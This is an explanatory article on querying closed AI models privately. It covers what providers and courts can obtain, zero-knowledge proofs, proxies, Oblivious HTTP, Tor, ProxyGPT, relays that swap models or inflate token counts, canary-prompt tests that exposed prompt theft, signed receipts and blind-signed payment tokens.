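# Querying closed AI models privately with zero-knowledge proofs and proxies

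## What a provider learns from a query, and what can be hidden

A closed model is an AI model whose provider, the company that runs it, does not release its weights, the numbers that training produces. Other people can use the model only by sending it queries. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed models. An ordinary query gives the provider the user's prompt and identity, and repeated queries also reveal the user's pattern of use.

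Private querying is an attempt to reveal less to the provider. Some methods are simple, such as using a proxy, an intermediary that passes queries to the provider and returns the answers. Others come from cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. These methods have different aims that people easily confuse: hiding who asks, hiding what they ask, and proving that the right model answered. A method that does one of these well often doesn't help with the others.

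### From keyboard to answer

Suppose someone in Palo Alto uses a phone to ask a chatbot where to get antidepressants. Ken Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who builds software for anonymous AI chat, gives this example in an interview on The Brave Technologist podcast, *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*.

The app encrypts the question before sending it. Anyone watching the connection, such as the owner of a café's wifi or the phone company, sees the phone's network address, the address of the provider's server, the time and the amount of data, but not the text. A proxy further along the route, if the user has one, may see as much as the provider does or almost nothing, depending on whether it can decrypt what it forwards.

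The encryption ends at the provider's systems or at a contractor's. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, Cloudflare, a network company, decrypts requests to OpenAI's American and European regional addresses, and from then on the question is readable text. OpenAI also collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). With each visit, it collects the network address, browser, device identifiers and time, and it works out the general area the request came from.

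According to Liu's collaborator Erik Chi, of the University of Michigan, the provider stores the prompt in plain text and probably runs classifiers over it to look for harmful requests, and its staff can read it if they choose. If the chatbot has a memory feature, Chi expects a model to summarise the conversation afterwards and add the summary to a lasting profile of the user. In a proposed class action reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations. OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days unless it has safety or legal reasons to keep them, but Chi points out that they still belong to the user's account until then.

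If the user has a paid plan, the payment company learns a name, an amount, a date and the fact that the money went to an AI provider, but never sees the question. The payment also ties the account to a legal identity, so an invented account name offers little privacy.

### What a court can demand later

A court can obtain only the queries that someone has kept, but it can also order a provider to keep them. In the copyright suit that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones, and content sent through its API, the interface through which other companies' software queries a model. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says this duty ended on 26 September 2025, but that the company still holds some data from April to September of that year. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT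 creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that a federal judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million chat logs, rejecting the objection that this would invade users' privacy. OpenAI described the logs as a random sample of consumer conversations, which could include people with no connection to the dispute, and said it was removing personal details. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a further 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

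Other orders concern one person. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, in lawsuits that victims, their families and the government of British Columbia had filed against OpenAI (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes two earlier American cases. In *United States v. Heppner* the judge held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, even though he meant them to inform talks with his lawyer. In the other, the Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant that compelled an AI company to search for prompts on certain child abuse topics and identify whoever had written them. An investigator can therefore start with the content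 of a prompt, without knowing who wrote it.

Providers can address the problem of stored records with zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a query. OpenAI normally keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer where the law requires. ZDR removes prompts and answers from these logs, but customers need OpenAI's approval to use it. It does not cover uploaded files, batch jobs or stored conversations, and encrypted intermediate results may stay on the processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, an exception that its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) repeats. The company classes account records, billing and usage statistics as "system data", separate from customer content, and confirms that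 ZDR does not change its administrative audit logs.

ZDR is also not available everywhere. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default on its strongest models, reasoning that some misuse can be seen only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get ZDR for a limited time on those models that are generally available, but only for their own internal applications.

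ZDR offers some protection. OpenAI says the 2025 preservation order did not affect ZDR customers' data because there was no stored data to preserve. But ZDR covers only storage. The provider still receives the prompt, runs automated checks on it and knows which account sent it, and the customer has to trust that the provider deletes the data.

### Identity, content and metadata

The information a provider can learn from a query falls into three categories: identity, content and metadata. Identity covers details of the person or organisation behind the query, such as a name, date of birth or cardholder. Content is the text of the prompt and the answer, with any files. Metadata is the network address, account, time, length and price that accompany the query. An account number is metadata, while the name on file for that account is identity.

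One of these kinds of information can reveal another, so protecting only one of them can fail. A network address can lead to a household, and a CV pasted into a prompt identifies its author whatever the account name. Metadata can link queries even without a name. A commenter on a proposal for anonymous payment gave the example of a user who asks about a local restaurant and, in another window, about overthrowing the Iranian government. A provider that can link the two queries knows where the person asking about the overthrow eats. Unlinkability prevents this. It means that an observer cannot tell whether two queries, or a query and a payment, come from the same person. How much protection it gives depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of users any of whom could be the sender, so an anonymous service with only three users does not protect them much.

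Investigators ask for names and metadata more often than for text. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data in the first half of 2026, and 146 for content. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 224 non-content requests and disclosed data in response to 146 of them. It received 75 content requests and disclosed data in response to 62. Anthropic reported 20 non-content requests and 2 content requests for that earlier period. A design that protects only the prompt would not protect against the more common kind of request.

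How much each heading matters depends on who is asking, and three users will serve as test cases from here on.

The first is the patient, a private person with a medical question. Thousands of people might type the same words, and the question is sensitive only because of who sent it. Liu calls such questions identity-bound. Breaking the link between name and query gives the patient most of the protection they need.

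An anonymous account does little to protect a firm with confidential documents. A draft merger agreement, for example, names its parties on the first page, and the harm comes from anyone reading the text at all. Liu calls this a content-bound query and concedes that anonymity alone is not enough to protect it.

An evaluator uses secret test questions to measure what a closed model can do. If the provider keeps the questions, they may end up in training data, and later scores would then measure memorisation. If the provider recognises the evaluator's account, it could in principle serve a better-behaved model than ordinary customers get. The evaluator therefore wants to hide its identity and its questions, and to get evidence of which model replied, but no single method does all three.

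### What a zero-knowledge proof is

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover makes the proof and a verifier checks it. For example, the verifier might be a colour-blind man with two pens that look identical to him, and the prover a friend who tells him that one is red and the other green. He doubts it, so he shows her one pen in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and chooses whether to swap the pens. He then brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. They do this twenty times, and she is right every time.

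The procedure has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier ends up convinced. A friend who sees two colours can always answer.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover almost never succeeds. With two pens of the same colour the friend could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.
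- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The man still has no idea which pen is red.

The last property holds even though he received twenty answers, because he did the swapping himself and knew each correct answer beforehand. He could have written out the whole exchange alone, so he learned nothing from it. The formal definition follows the same idea: a proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the secret could simulate what the verifier sees.

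Proofs for use on computers usually drop the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover derives the verifier's random challenges from a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and sends everything as one message. Such proofs can also establish everyday facts. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) give the example of a barman who has to look at a whole driving licence to check one fact. A proof can show that the holder is over the legal drinking age without revealing their name, address or date of birth. Loeb & Loeb's article compares this to a doorman who inspects the card and tells the bartender only that the guest may come in. The bartender learns just as little from a zero-knowledge proof, but nobody at the door has to read the card.

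Such proofs often refer to a commitment, a short published value that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot change the data later. The owner usually combines the data *m* with a long random string *r* and publishes the hash *c* = H(*m*, *r*). To open the commitment, the owner reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. The owner cannot swap the data because nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same hash. The random string stops outsiders from checking guesses. Without it, if the hidden data were just "yes" or "no", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched. An evaluator might commit to test questions before a test and show afterwards that they had not changed. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can prove a fact about the data without opening the commitment.

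### What such a proof cannot hide

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secret from the verifier, but it does not hide a prompt from a provider that must read the prompt to run the model. Much popular writing gets this wrong, partly because "zero-knowledge" sounds like a description of a service that knows nothing. Even specialists use the term that way. Liu says that an anonymising intermediary has to be "zero knowledge", meaning that it sees neither the user's identity nor the prompts. That property depends on how the service routes and encrypts traffic, not on a zero-knowledge proof.

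The provider ordinarily has to see the prompt because it does the computing. A model's answer is a function *f*(*w*, *x*) of the weights *w* and the prompt *x*. A proof can convince somebody who does not know *x* that the result is correct, but some party has to calculate the result first, and that party ordinarily needs both *w* and *x* in readable form. The provider of a closed model does not release *w*, so the user has to send *x*. A user could instead run an open model on their own hardware, though one participant in the discussion of the payment proposal mentioned above estimated that the hardware for a leading model would cost about $50,000.

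*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes letting a user deposit money once and then attach to each query a proof that the deposit covers it. The server still reads the query itself. In the discussion of the proposal, a critic objected that there is little point in hiding identity while the prompts are readable, and a defender replied that the scheme solves "payment unlinkability, not content anonymity". The objection is right for the firm, which needs to hide what its prompts say, but mostly wrong for the patient, whose identity was the sensitive part, although a long enough run of prompts may identify a person by subject and style.

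Someone querying a closed model can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the query is paid for without revealing which deposit the money came from, as in Crapis and Buterin's scheme. Blind signatures, an older tool, do a similar job. The signer signs a message without seeing it and will not recognise it later.

A proof can also show that a prompt meets a rule, such as staying under a length limit or coming from an approved source. This is useful only when the checker cannot see the prompt, as with a proxy that forwards encrypted queries. A provider that reads the prompt can check the rule itself.

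In the remaining use of zero-knowledge proofs, the roles are reversed: the provider is the prover and its weights are the secret. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, points out that a provider could answer with a different model and users couldn't tell. In Wang's scheme, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights and sends a proof with each answer that the committed model produced it. This helps the evaluator a good deal, but the provider can still read the test questions.

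### Hiding the prompt itself

To keep the prompt from the provider, the computation itself has to change, and there are three main ways to do that.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its memory. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside, so a user can check it before sending anything.

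Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The provider would run the model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer that only the user can read. Bluemke and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for simple tasks.

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several servers compute a result together without any of them seeing the whole input. It needs less computation than homomorphic encryption but many more messages between the servers, and the input is no longer private if the servers combine what they hold.

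The table matches each method to what it hides and from whom, assuming that the method works as designed.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Network address, and the account if users share the proxy's | Provider | The prompt, to the provider and sometimes to the proxy |
| Blind-signed tokens | Which payment funded a query | Provider | Prompt, network address, timing |
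| Zero-knowledge usage credits | Which deposit funded a query, and which queries share a deposit | Provider | Prompt, network address, timing |
| Removing identifying text | Names and other details in the prompt | Provider, and any proxy that can read the prompt | The rest of the prompt, and the account |
| Zero data retention | Past prompts and answers | Courts, intruders and staff who come later | Everything during processing; account and billing records |
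| Model in a TEE | Prompt and answer | Provider, as operator of the machine | Account, length, timing |
| FHE | Prompt and answer | Provider | Account, size of the data, timing |
| MPC | Prompt and answer | Each server on its own | Account, size of the data, timing |
| Proof that the committed model ran | The weights | User | Prompt and account, to the provider |

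## Routing queries through a proxy

A proxy hides the user by forwarding the query from its own network address, and often its own account. Proxy designs differ in how many intermediaries handle the query and what each one learns.

### One trusted proxy

In the simplest arrangement, many people send their queries through one company. Duck.ai, a service of the search company DuckDuckGo, works this way and needs no login. The user's browser encrypts the prompt for the proxy. The proxy decrypts it, removes the user's network address and sends the prompt to the provider over a second encrypted connection. It uses its own account, so all users' queries appear to the provider to come from a single customer. The answer comes back the same way.

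The anonymity set can't be larger than the proxy's user base. *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey et al., 2024, revised 2025) puts Duck.ai at roughly 400,000 users a month in early 2025, against 594 million for ChatGPT. The set is far smaller in any one minute, and the provider sees when each query arrives. The provider can also tell which messages belong to one conversation, because a chat model needs the earlier messages resent with each new one.

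The proxy's operator can see the user's address, prompt and answer together, as well as the user's name if it charges by card. The user therefore has to trust the operator instead of the provider. That may still be better for the patient if the operator keeps no logs, because it would then have little to give a court. It is worse for the firm, because two companies can now read its draft merger agreement.

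### Two hops: Oblivious HTTP

Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard that Martin Thomson and Christopher Wood wrote in 2024, divides this knowledge between two servers. The relay learns the user's address, and the gateway learns the text. The gateway holds a private key and publishes the matching public key, so anyone can encrypt a message that only the gateway can open. A query goes through these steps:

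1. The user's software fetches the gateway's public key.
2. It makes a fresh key pair for this one query, combines the private half with the gateway's public key to get a shared secret, and encrypts the whole request.
3. It sends the encrypted request to the relay, which sees the user's address and the time and size of the request, but can't read it.
4. The relay forwards the request to the gateway from its own address.
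5. The gateway works out the same secret from its private key, decrypts the request and passes it to the model.
6. The gateway encrypts the answer with a key derived from that secret. The relay carries it back, and only the user's software can decrypt it.

Whoever holds the gateway's private key can read the text of a query. If the provider holds it, the provider reads the text, but only the relay sees the user's address. If a company independent of the relay holds it and queries the provider under its own account, that company and the provider both read the text, but neither sees the user's address. If the relay's operator also holds the key, it can decrypt the request it received from the user's address and so learns everything a single trusted proxy would, even if the relay and gateway run in different data centres or under different brand names.

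A proxy company can't set up the strongest version alone, because the provider has to run a gateway. Pham and colleagues note that Private Cloud Compute, Apple's design for its own models, uses an outside company's relay.

The user's software also needs the right public key. A dishonest gateway could give each user a different key and use it to identify them, so the software should check that everyone gets the same one. If the relay operator's website supplies the encryption code, the operator could substitute its own key.

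Even with the right encryption key, an ordinary API request contains an account key inside the encrypted part, which identifies the customer to the provider. Oblivious HTTP therefore doesn't hide customers' identities from a provider that charges for queries unless users share an account or can pay anonymously. A smaller drawback is that the 2024 standard encrypts each answer as one complete message, so a chatbot that shows words as the model writes them needs an extension that sends the answer in pieces.

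### Tor

Tor is a free network of servers that volunteers run. The user's software picks three of them and wraps its traffic in three layers of encryption. Each server removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the rest. Of the three servers' operators, only the first can see the user's address and only the last can see the destination. None of them can read the prompt, because the usual encryption between browser and provider sits inside the Tor layers.

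Users may still need an account when they connect over Tor. According to Pham and colleagues, in May 2025 Claude, DeepSeek and Poe always required a login, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok allowed limited use without one, but not over Tor. Websites can easily recognise Tor traffic because the addresses of Tor's exit servers are public. If someone logs in over Tor to an account they paid for by card, Tor hides their location, but the provider can still identify them from the payment.

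Tor is also vulnerable to anyone who can watch traffic both entering and leaving the network. Tor passes data on quickly, so the observer can match incoming and outgoing traffic by timing and volume.

### Volunteer proxies: ProxyGPT

ProxyGPT, a prototype that Pham and colleagues built at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gets around the account requirement by having volunteers lend their accounts. A volunteer installs a browser extension, logs in to ChatGPT or Claude and leaves a window open. The extension types strangers' questions into the chatbot's page and clicks the send button, so the provider doesn't have to change anything.

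The user opens the project's website over Tor and chooses a volunteer from a list that gives each one's speed, workload and share of complaints. The user's browser encrypts the question so that only that volunteer can read it. A server called the broker holds the encrypted message until the volunteer's extension collects it. The extension decrypts the question, sends it to the chatbot and returns the encrypted answer. Both sides reach the broker through Tor, so the volunteer never learns the user's address. But the volunteer and the provider can both read the question and the answer.

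A volunteer could also make up an answer. To catch this, the broker sends test questions that look like ordinary ones and, for these questions only, asks for proof of the chatbot's reply. The proof relies on TLSNotary, a protocol in which a separate server, the notary, takes part in the volunteer's encrypted connection to the chatbot. The volunteer never holds all the keys needed to forge the record, but can black out login details before showing it. Each of these audits took about 100 to 130 seconds, and audits timed out when the notary was more than 800 kilometres away.

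Volunteers who pass an audit earn a digital coin, based on blind signatures, that they can spend on their own queries. A coin earned by relaying questions to ChatGPT can't buy ChatGPT queries. OpenAI could identify volunteers by sending marked questions through them. If they spent their coins on ChatGPT, OpenAI could then narrow its search for the sender of an anonymous query to those volunteers.

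Pham and colleagues score anonymity with a formula that applies to any proxy. Suppose the provider suspects *n* users and gives user *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of having sent the query. The degree of anonymity is

−(Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*) / log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

The score equals 1 when all the users are equally likely and 0 when the provider is certain of one of them, although the paper's description of the scale reverses these values. With four suspects at 25% each, the score is 1. If the provider thinks one is 70% likely and the others 10% each, the score falls to about 0.68. Three equally likely users also score 1, so the score means little without the size of the set.

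A provider can shift these probabilities by comparing writing styles. It could also hide a pattern in the wording of an answer. If the user later pasted that answer into a chat under their own name, the provider could link that chat to the original query, and no proxy would prevent this.

In a test with 30 short requests, such as one for a few paragraphs about a country, users waited 15.4 seconds on average for a complete answer. The volunteer's exchange with ChatGPT took 8.3 seconds of this, and sending messages over Tor took about 7.1.

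The researchers also interviewed five people who had each sent at least five queries and taken a turn as a volunteer. All five would recommend ProxyGPT for sensitive questions but said the wait was the main obstacle to regular use. Three worried that strangers' questions would clutter their chat history or cause them legal trouble, and a filter for harmful requests only partly reassured them. Five interviews can't show whether enough people would volunteer, though they can uncover usability problems. Most providers also forbid automated use of their chat pages, so volunteers might lose their accounts.

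### Mix networks

A mix network gives up speed to protect users from an observer who watches both ends. Each server waits until it has a batch of equally sized messages, removes a layer of encryption from each, shuffles them and sends them out together. An observer who sees 100 messages go in and 100 come out can't match them by order or timing. funion likewise stores and delays AI queries.

If a server collects 100 queries before forwarding them and ten arrive each minute, the first query waits about ten minutes, and its answer may be delayed again on the way back. This is too slow for conversation, but it could suit the evaluator, who can leave test questions to run overnight. The batch must also include other people's queries, since a batch from a single sender doesn't hide who sent it.

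The table compares the designs, assuming for Oblivious HTTP that the relay's operator does not hold the gateway's key.

| Design | Who sees the address | Who sees prompt and answer | Added delay | Who could link address and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy with a shared account | Proxy | Proxy and provider | One extra stop; no measurement | The proxy alone |
| Oblivious HTTP | Relay | Gateway and provider | One or two extra stops; no measurement | Relay and gateway together |
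| Tor, directly to the provider | First Tor server | Provider | No separate measurement | First Tor server and provider, by comparing times |
| ProxyGPT | First Tor server | Volunteer and provider | About 7 seconds | First Tor server and either volunteer or provider, by comparing times |
| Mix network | First mix server | Provider, and the last server if it decrypts the query | Depends on the batch; can be many minutes | All the mix servers together |

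### Swapped models and padded bills

Most people who use an intermediary want a lower price, an easier way to pay, or a model they can't buy in their country, rather than privacy. The companies that serve them are called relays, or shadow APIs when they are unofficial. Each is a single trusted proxy, and researchers have begun to test whether these companies are trustworthy.

An audit by Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs that appeared in 187 research papers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) reports that the services' usefulness differed from that of the official models by up to 47.21%, and that 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a fingerprint check, a statistical test of which model is answering. The audit evaluated only three of the 17 services, so these figures come from a small sample.

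Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. They chose questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss, then sent them to the relays and the official API at the same time. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others gave answers that differed significantly from the official ones for at least one model. With groups this small, the difference between them could be chance (p = 0.07).

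A relay that substitutes a cheaper model would produce this result, but so would changed instructions, changed settings or stored answers, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven changed status, although six relays failed in both rounds. An evaluator who checks a relay only once may therefore be measuring a different service a month later.

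The researchers also looked at tool calls, which are instructions in a model's output for the user's software to do something, such as run a command. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round although the request had switched them off, but none did in the second. The researchers confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and setup questions, though this check would have missed a relay that attacks only longer sessions or only users with valuable credentials.

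For the same request, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for) than the official API did. Sixty thousand tokens is about the length of a short novel. At the six services where the researchers could check account balances, the charge exactly matched the listed price for the reported tokens. One of these services had reported extra tokens and charged for them. A customer who checks only the price per token would miss the overcharge. The relay might have added hidden text to the prompt or inflated the count, and the bill doesn't show which.

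Wu and colleagues didn't choose their 20 relays at random. They left out services that took only cryptocurrency or had no English interface, and they sent every request from the United States. Their rates therefore can't be generalized to the whole market.

### The planted secrets of November 2026

None of these tests would catch a relay that returns perfect answers but keeps a copy of every prompt. To find out whether anyone was reading prompts, the industrial security company Dragos filled them with bait. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of the hacking tool Metasploit, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

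Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained web links and login keys for Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked, but opened empty accounts that recorded every use. Each link and key appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt.

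Attackers stole keys from three hosting companies and used them, and none of the companies knew of the theft until Dragos told them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes the largest theft, in which the attackers took all of the couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent in requests to one company during a few short periods in late October. Some of the keys were in requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos believes the attackers copied requests as they arrived. If so, a promise not to store prompts couldn't have protected the keys. In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests did have a zero data retention setting. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied requests from real customers, which the hosting companies were handling at the same time.

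Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking into any system. On an open marketplace for AI computing, sellers offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and read the prompts they received. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to a server with them. Another company was forwarding some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them. Dragos traced about two thousand routes that prompts took, and several hundred passed through a system it couldn't identify.

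From July to October, a Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name opened links in over half the prompts its models received, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Someone posted one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, and KBY Technologies concludes that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the person could also have found the link in a stored list of links.

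OpenRouter is a company that passes requests to many AI hosts through a single API. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest by the anoni.net community, reports that the security system of the Chinese developer MiniMax had been extracting links from some forwarded requests, storing them and automatically opening some of them, even when the requests were marked zero retention. On 24 November, MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's account of the findings. It said it had switched the system off on the affected routes, deleted the stored links and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked.

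OpenRouter had published its own response, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), two days earlier. The company said it had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a host's access point for one model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. It notified potentially affected customers and began adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties, and requires assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's status. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

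OpenRouter didn't name the three hosts it removed. Relying on a post on X, Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. These may not be the three companies where Dragos found thefts. One leak has a public explanation. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that some customers' prompts from June and July leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents had published a credential that opened a private store of prompt samples. An intruder downloaded samples that included five planted credentials.

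When someone uses a planted key, that is strong evidence that they, or whoever gave it to them, obtained the prompt. An unused key is much weaker evidence that nobody obtained the prompt, because someone could read or store it without using the key. The three thefts detected are therefore a minimum, and the tests don't show what share of all prompts leaks.

A privacy setting at one company may not bind the next company on the route. According to the anoni.net digest, OpenRouter customers can restrict each API request to zero-retention endpoints, or exclude hosts that may keep data. The account setting that blocks training on prompts doesn't exclude hosts that only store them. Dragos also advises customers to choose the host themselves, check that the privacy setting changes the route, avoid resale marketplaces and plant secrets of their own. The firm could put such a key in a harmless test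 document before sending a real one.

### Signed receipts for requests and answers

Relays can alter requests and answers undetected because users cannot compare what they sent with what the provider received. Guan proposes a scheme called AEX, in which providers sign a receipt. AEX stands for "attestation extension", but it uses ordinary digital signatures and needs no special hardware.

The user's software adds a field to its request that asks for a receipt and includes a random number. The provider hashes the request and the answer separately, then signs the two hashes together. The user's software recomputes both hashes from what it sent and received, and checks the signature against the provider's public key. The random number makes it harder to link receipts for repeated requests. If the software marks the receipt as required, a service that can't issue one should return an error instead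 of an unsigned answer.

Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a request, for example to add a tracking number for fault reports. The user can therefore have the receipt cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. If it covers only certain fields, the receipt also records which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't add one unnoticed. If the user trusts an intermediary to rewrite requests or answers, that intermediary signs a receipt for each change.

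When an answer arrives in pieces, the receipt has to cover their order as well. AEX starts with a hash of the request, *c*<sub>0</sub>. For each new piece it hashes the previous result together with *h<sub>i</sub>*, a hash of the piece and its position:

*c<sub>i</sub>* = H(*c*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *h<sub>i</sub>*).

The provider signs the last value. If a relay removes, adds or reorders a piece, the user's software gets a different result.

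Receipts would expose several of the problems that Wu and colleagues found. A relay that substituted a cheaper model couldn't produce the official provider's signature. If a relay switched a tool back on or added hidden text to the prompt, the request would no longer match the receipt. If the signed answer includes the token count, the relay couldn't inflate the signed count, but it could still overcharge on its own bill.

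However, AEX requires the provider to take part, and Guan has tested it only in a local simulation. The user also has to know whose signature to expect, since a receipt signed by the relay doesn't prove that the answer came from the provider. Even the provider's signature doesn't prove which weights produced the answer or that the provider added no hidden instructions. A relay can also keep a copy of the prompt while delivering a correctly signed answer.

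## Paying with blind-signed tokens

A proxy can hide a user's network address, but an account or a bank card still identifies the user. With blind signatures, a company can sell prepaid tokens to customers it knows and later accept those tokens without being able to tell which customer bought them. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced blind signatures in the 1980s for untraceable payments, and *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a modern version.

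Chainbound's *Private API Credits*, a design for anonymous prepaid access to online services, explains blind signing with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A voter seals a ballot inside. An official checks the voter's identity and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the ballot. The vote counter can then see that the ballot is valid, even though the official never saw the vote.

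### From purchase to query

The issuer is the party that signs the tokens. It can be the provider or a company that resells access to the provider's models. A purchase and a later query go through these steps:

1. The user logs in and pays for, say, 100 queries. The issuer learns the user's name and the number of queries.
2. The user's software makes up 100 long random serial numbers and disguises each one with another random number, the blinding factor.
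3. The issuer signs the 100 disguised values without seeing the serial numbers.
4. The user's software removes the blinding factors. It now has 100 serial numbers with valid signatures, and the issuer has seen neither.
5. Later, without logging in, the software sends a query with one serial number and its signature.
6. The server checks the signature and looks for the serial number in its list of spent tokens. If the number isn't there, the server adds it and runs the query.

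### A worked example

RSA, the signature system in the original scheme, uses a public key of two numbers, *N* and *e*, and a private number *d*. To sign a message, the issuer raises it to the power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, dividing by *N*, and seeing whether the remainder is the message.

Take *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The user wants a signature on the message 5 and picks the blinding factor 2.

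- Blinding: 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. The user sends 7.
- Signing: 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543, which leaves 28. The issuer returns 28.
- Unblinding: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is the signature on 5.
- Checking: 14<sup>3</sup> = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

Dividing by 2 works because raising a number to the issuer's private power, 7, undoes the cubing. The issuer calculated (5 × 2<sup>3</sup>)<sup>7</sup>, which is the signature on 5 multiplied by 2<sup>21</sup>, and 2<sup>21</sup> leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33.

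The issuer has recorded the blinded message 7 and its signature 28 next to the user's name. Later it receives the message 5 with the signature 14, and from someone else the message 2 with the signature 29. It can't tell which message matches the record. A user who had blinded the message 2 with the factor 26 would also have sent 7, because 2 × 26<sup>3</sup> = 35,152 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and would also have received 28. Leaving aside multiples of 3 and 11, every message has exactly one blinding factor that fits the record. If users choose their factors at random, all the matches are equally plausible, and more computing power doesn't help the issuer.

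Anyone can forge signatures with numbers this small by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and working out *d*, so real keys have at least 2,048 bits. A forger could also pick a signature first, say 4, and cube it to get 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. This makes 4 a valid signature on the message 31, obtained without payment. Real systems prevent this by signing a padded hash of the serial number, so the forger would need to find a serial number that produces the right hash.

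### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is the most widely used standard for anonymous tokens, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* (2026). Cloudflare helped to write it so that people who had proved they were human could skip further CAPTCHAs. Apple, Google, and the Edge and Brave browsers also use it. The paid search engine Kagi uses it to let subscribers search without revealing which subscriber is searching, and a private AI service would use it in much the same way.

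The standard has two kinds of token. The first uses blind RSA signatures, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check it. The second is faster, but only someone with the issuer's secret key can check it. A provider that sells its own tokens can use either kind, but one that accepts tokens from an independent issuer would normally want the first, so that the issuer doesn't have to share its secret key.

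Before the issuer signs a token, the user can also build a label into it, such as a website's name and a date. The issuer doesn't see the label, but the website does and can refuse tokens meant for another site or day.

### Subscriptions and single calls

An issuer that signs tokens blindly can't tell whether a token is for a cheap model or an expensive one. It could use a separate key for each product. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Mao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses partially blind signatures, in which the user and the issuer agree on a visible part of the message and only the serial number stays hidden.

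In the pay-per-call scheme, the visible part of each token specifies the model and the maximum request length. The user buys a fixed number of tokens, logs out and spends one per query. The provider keeps a list of used signatures.

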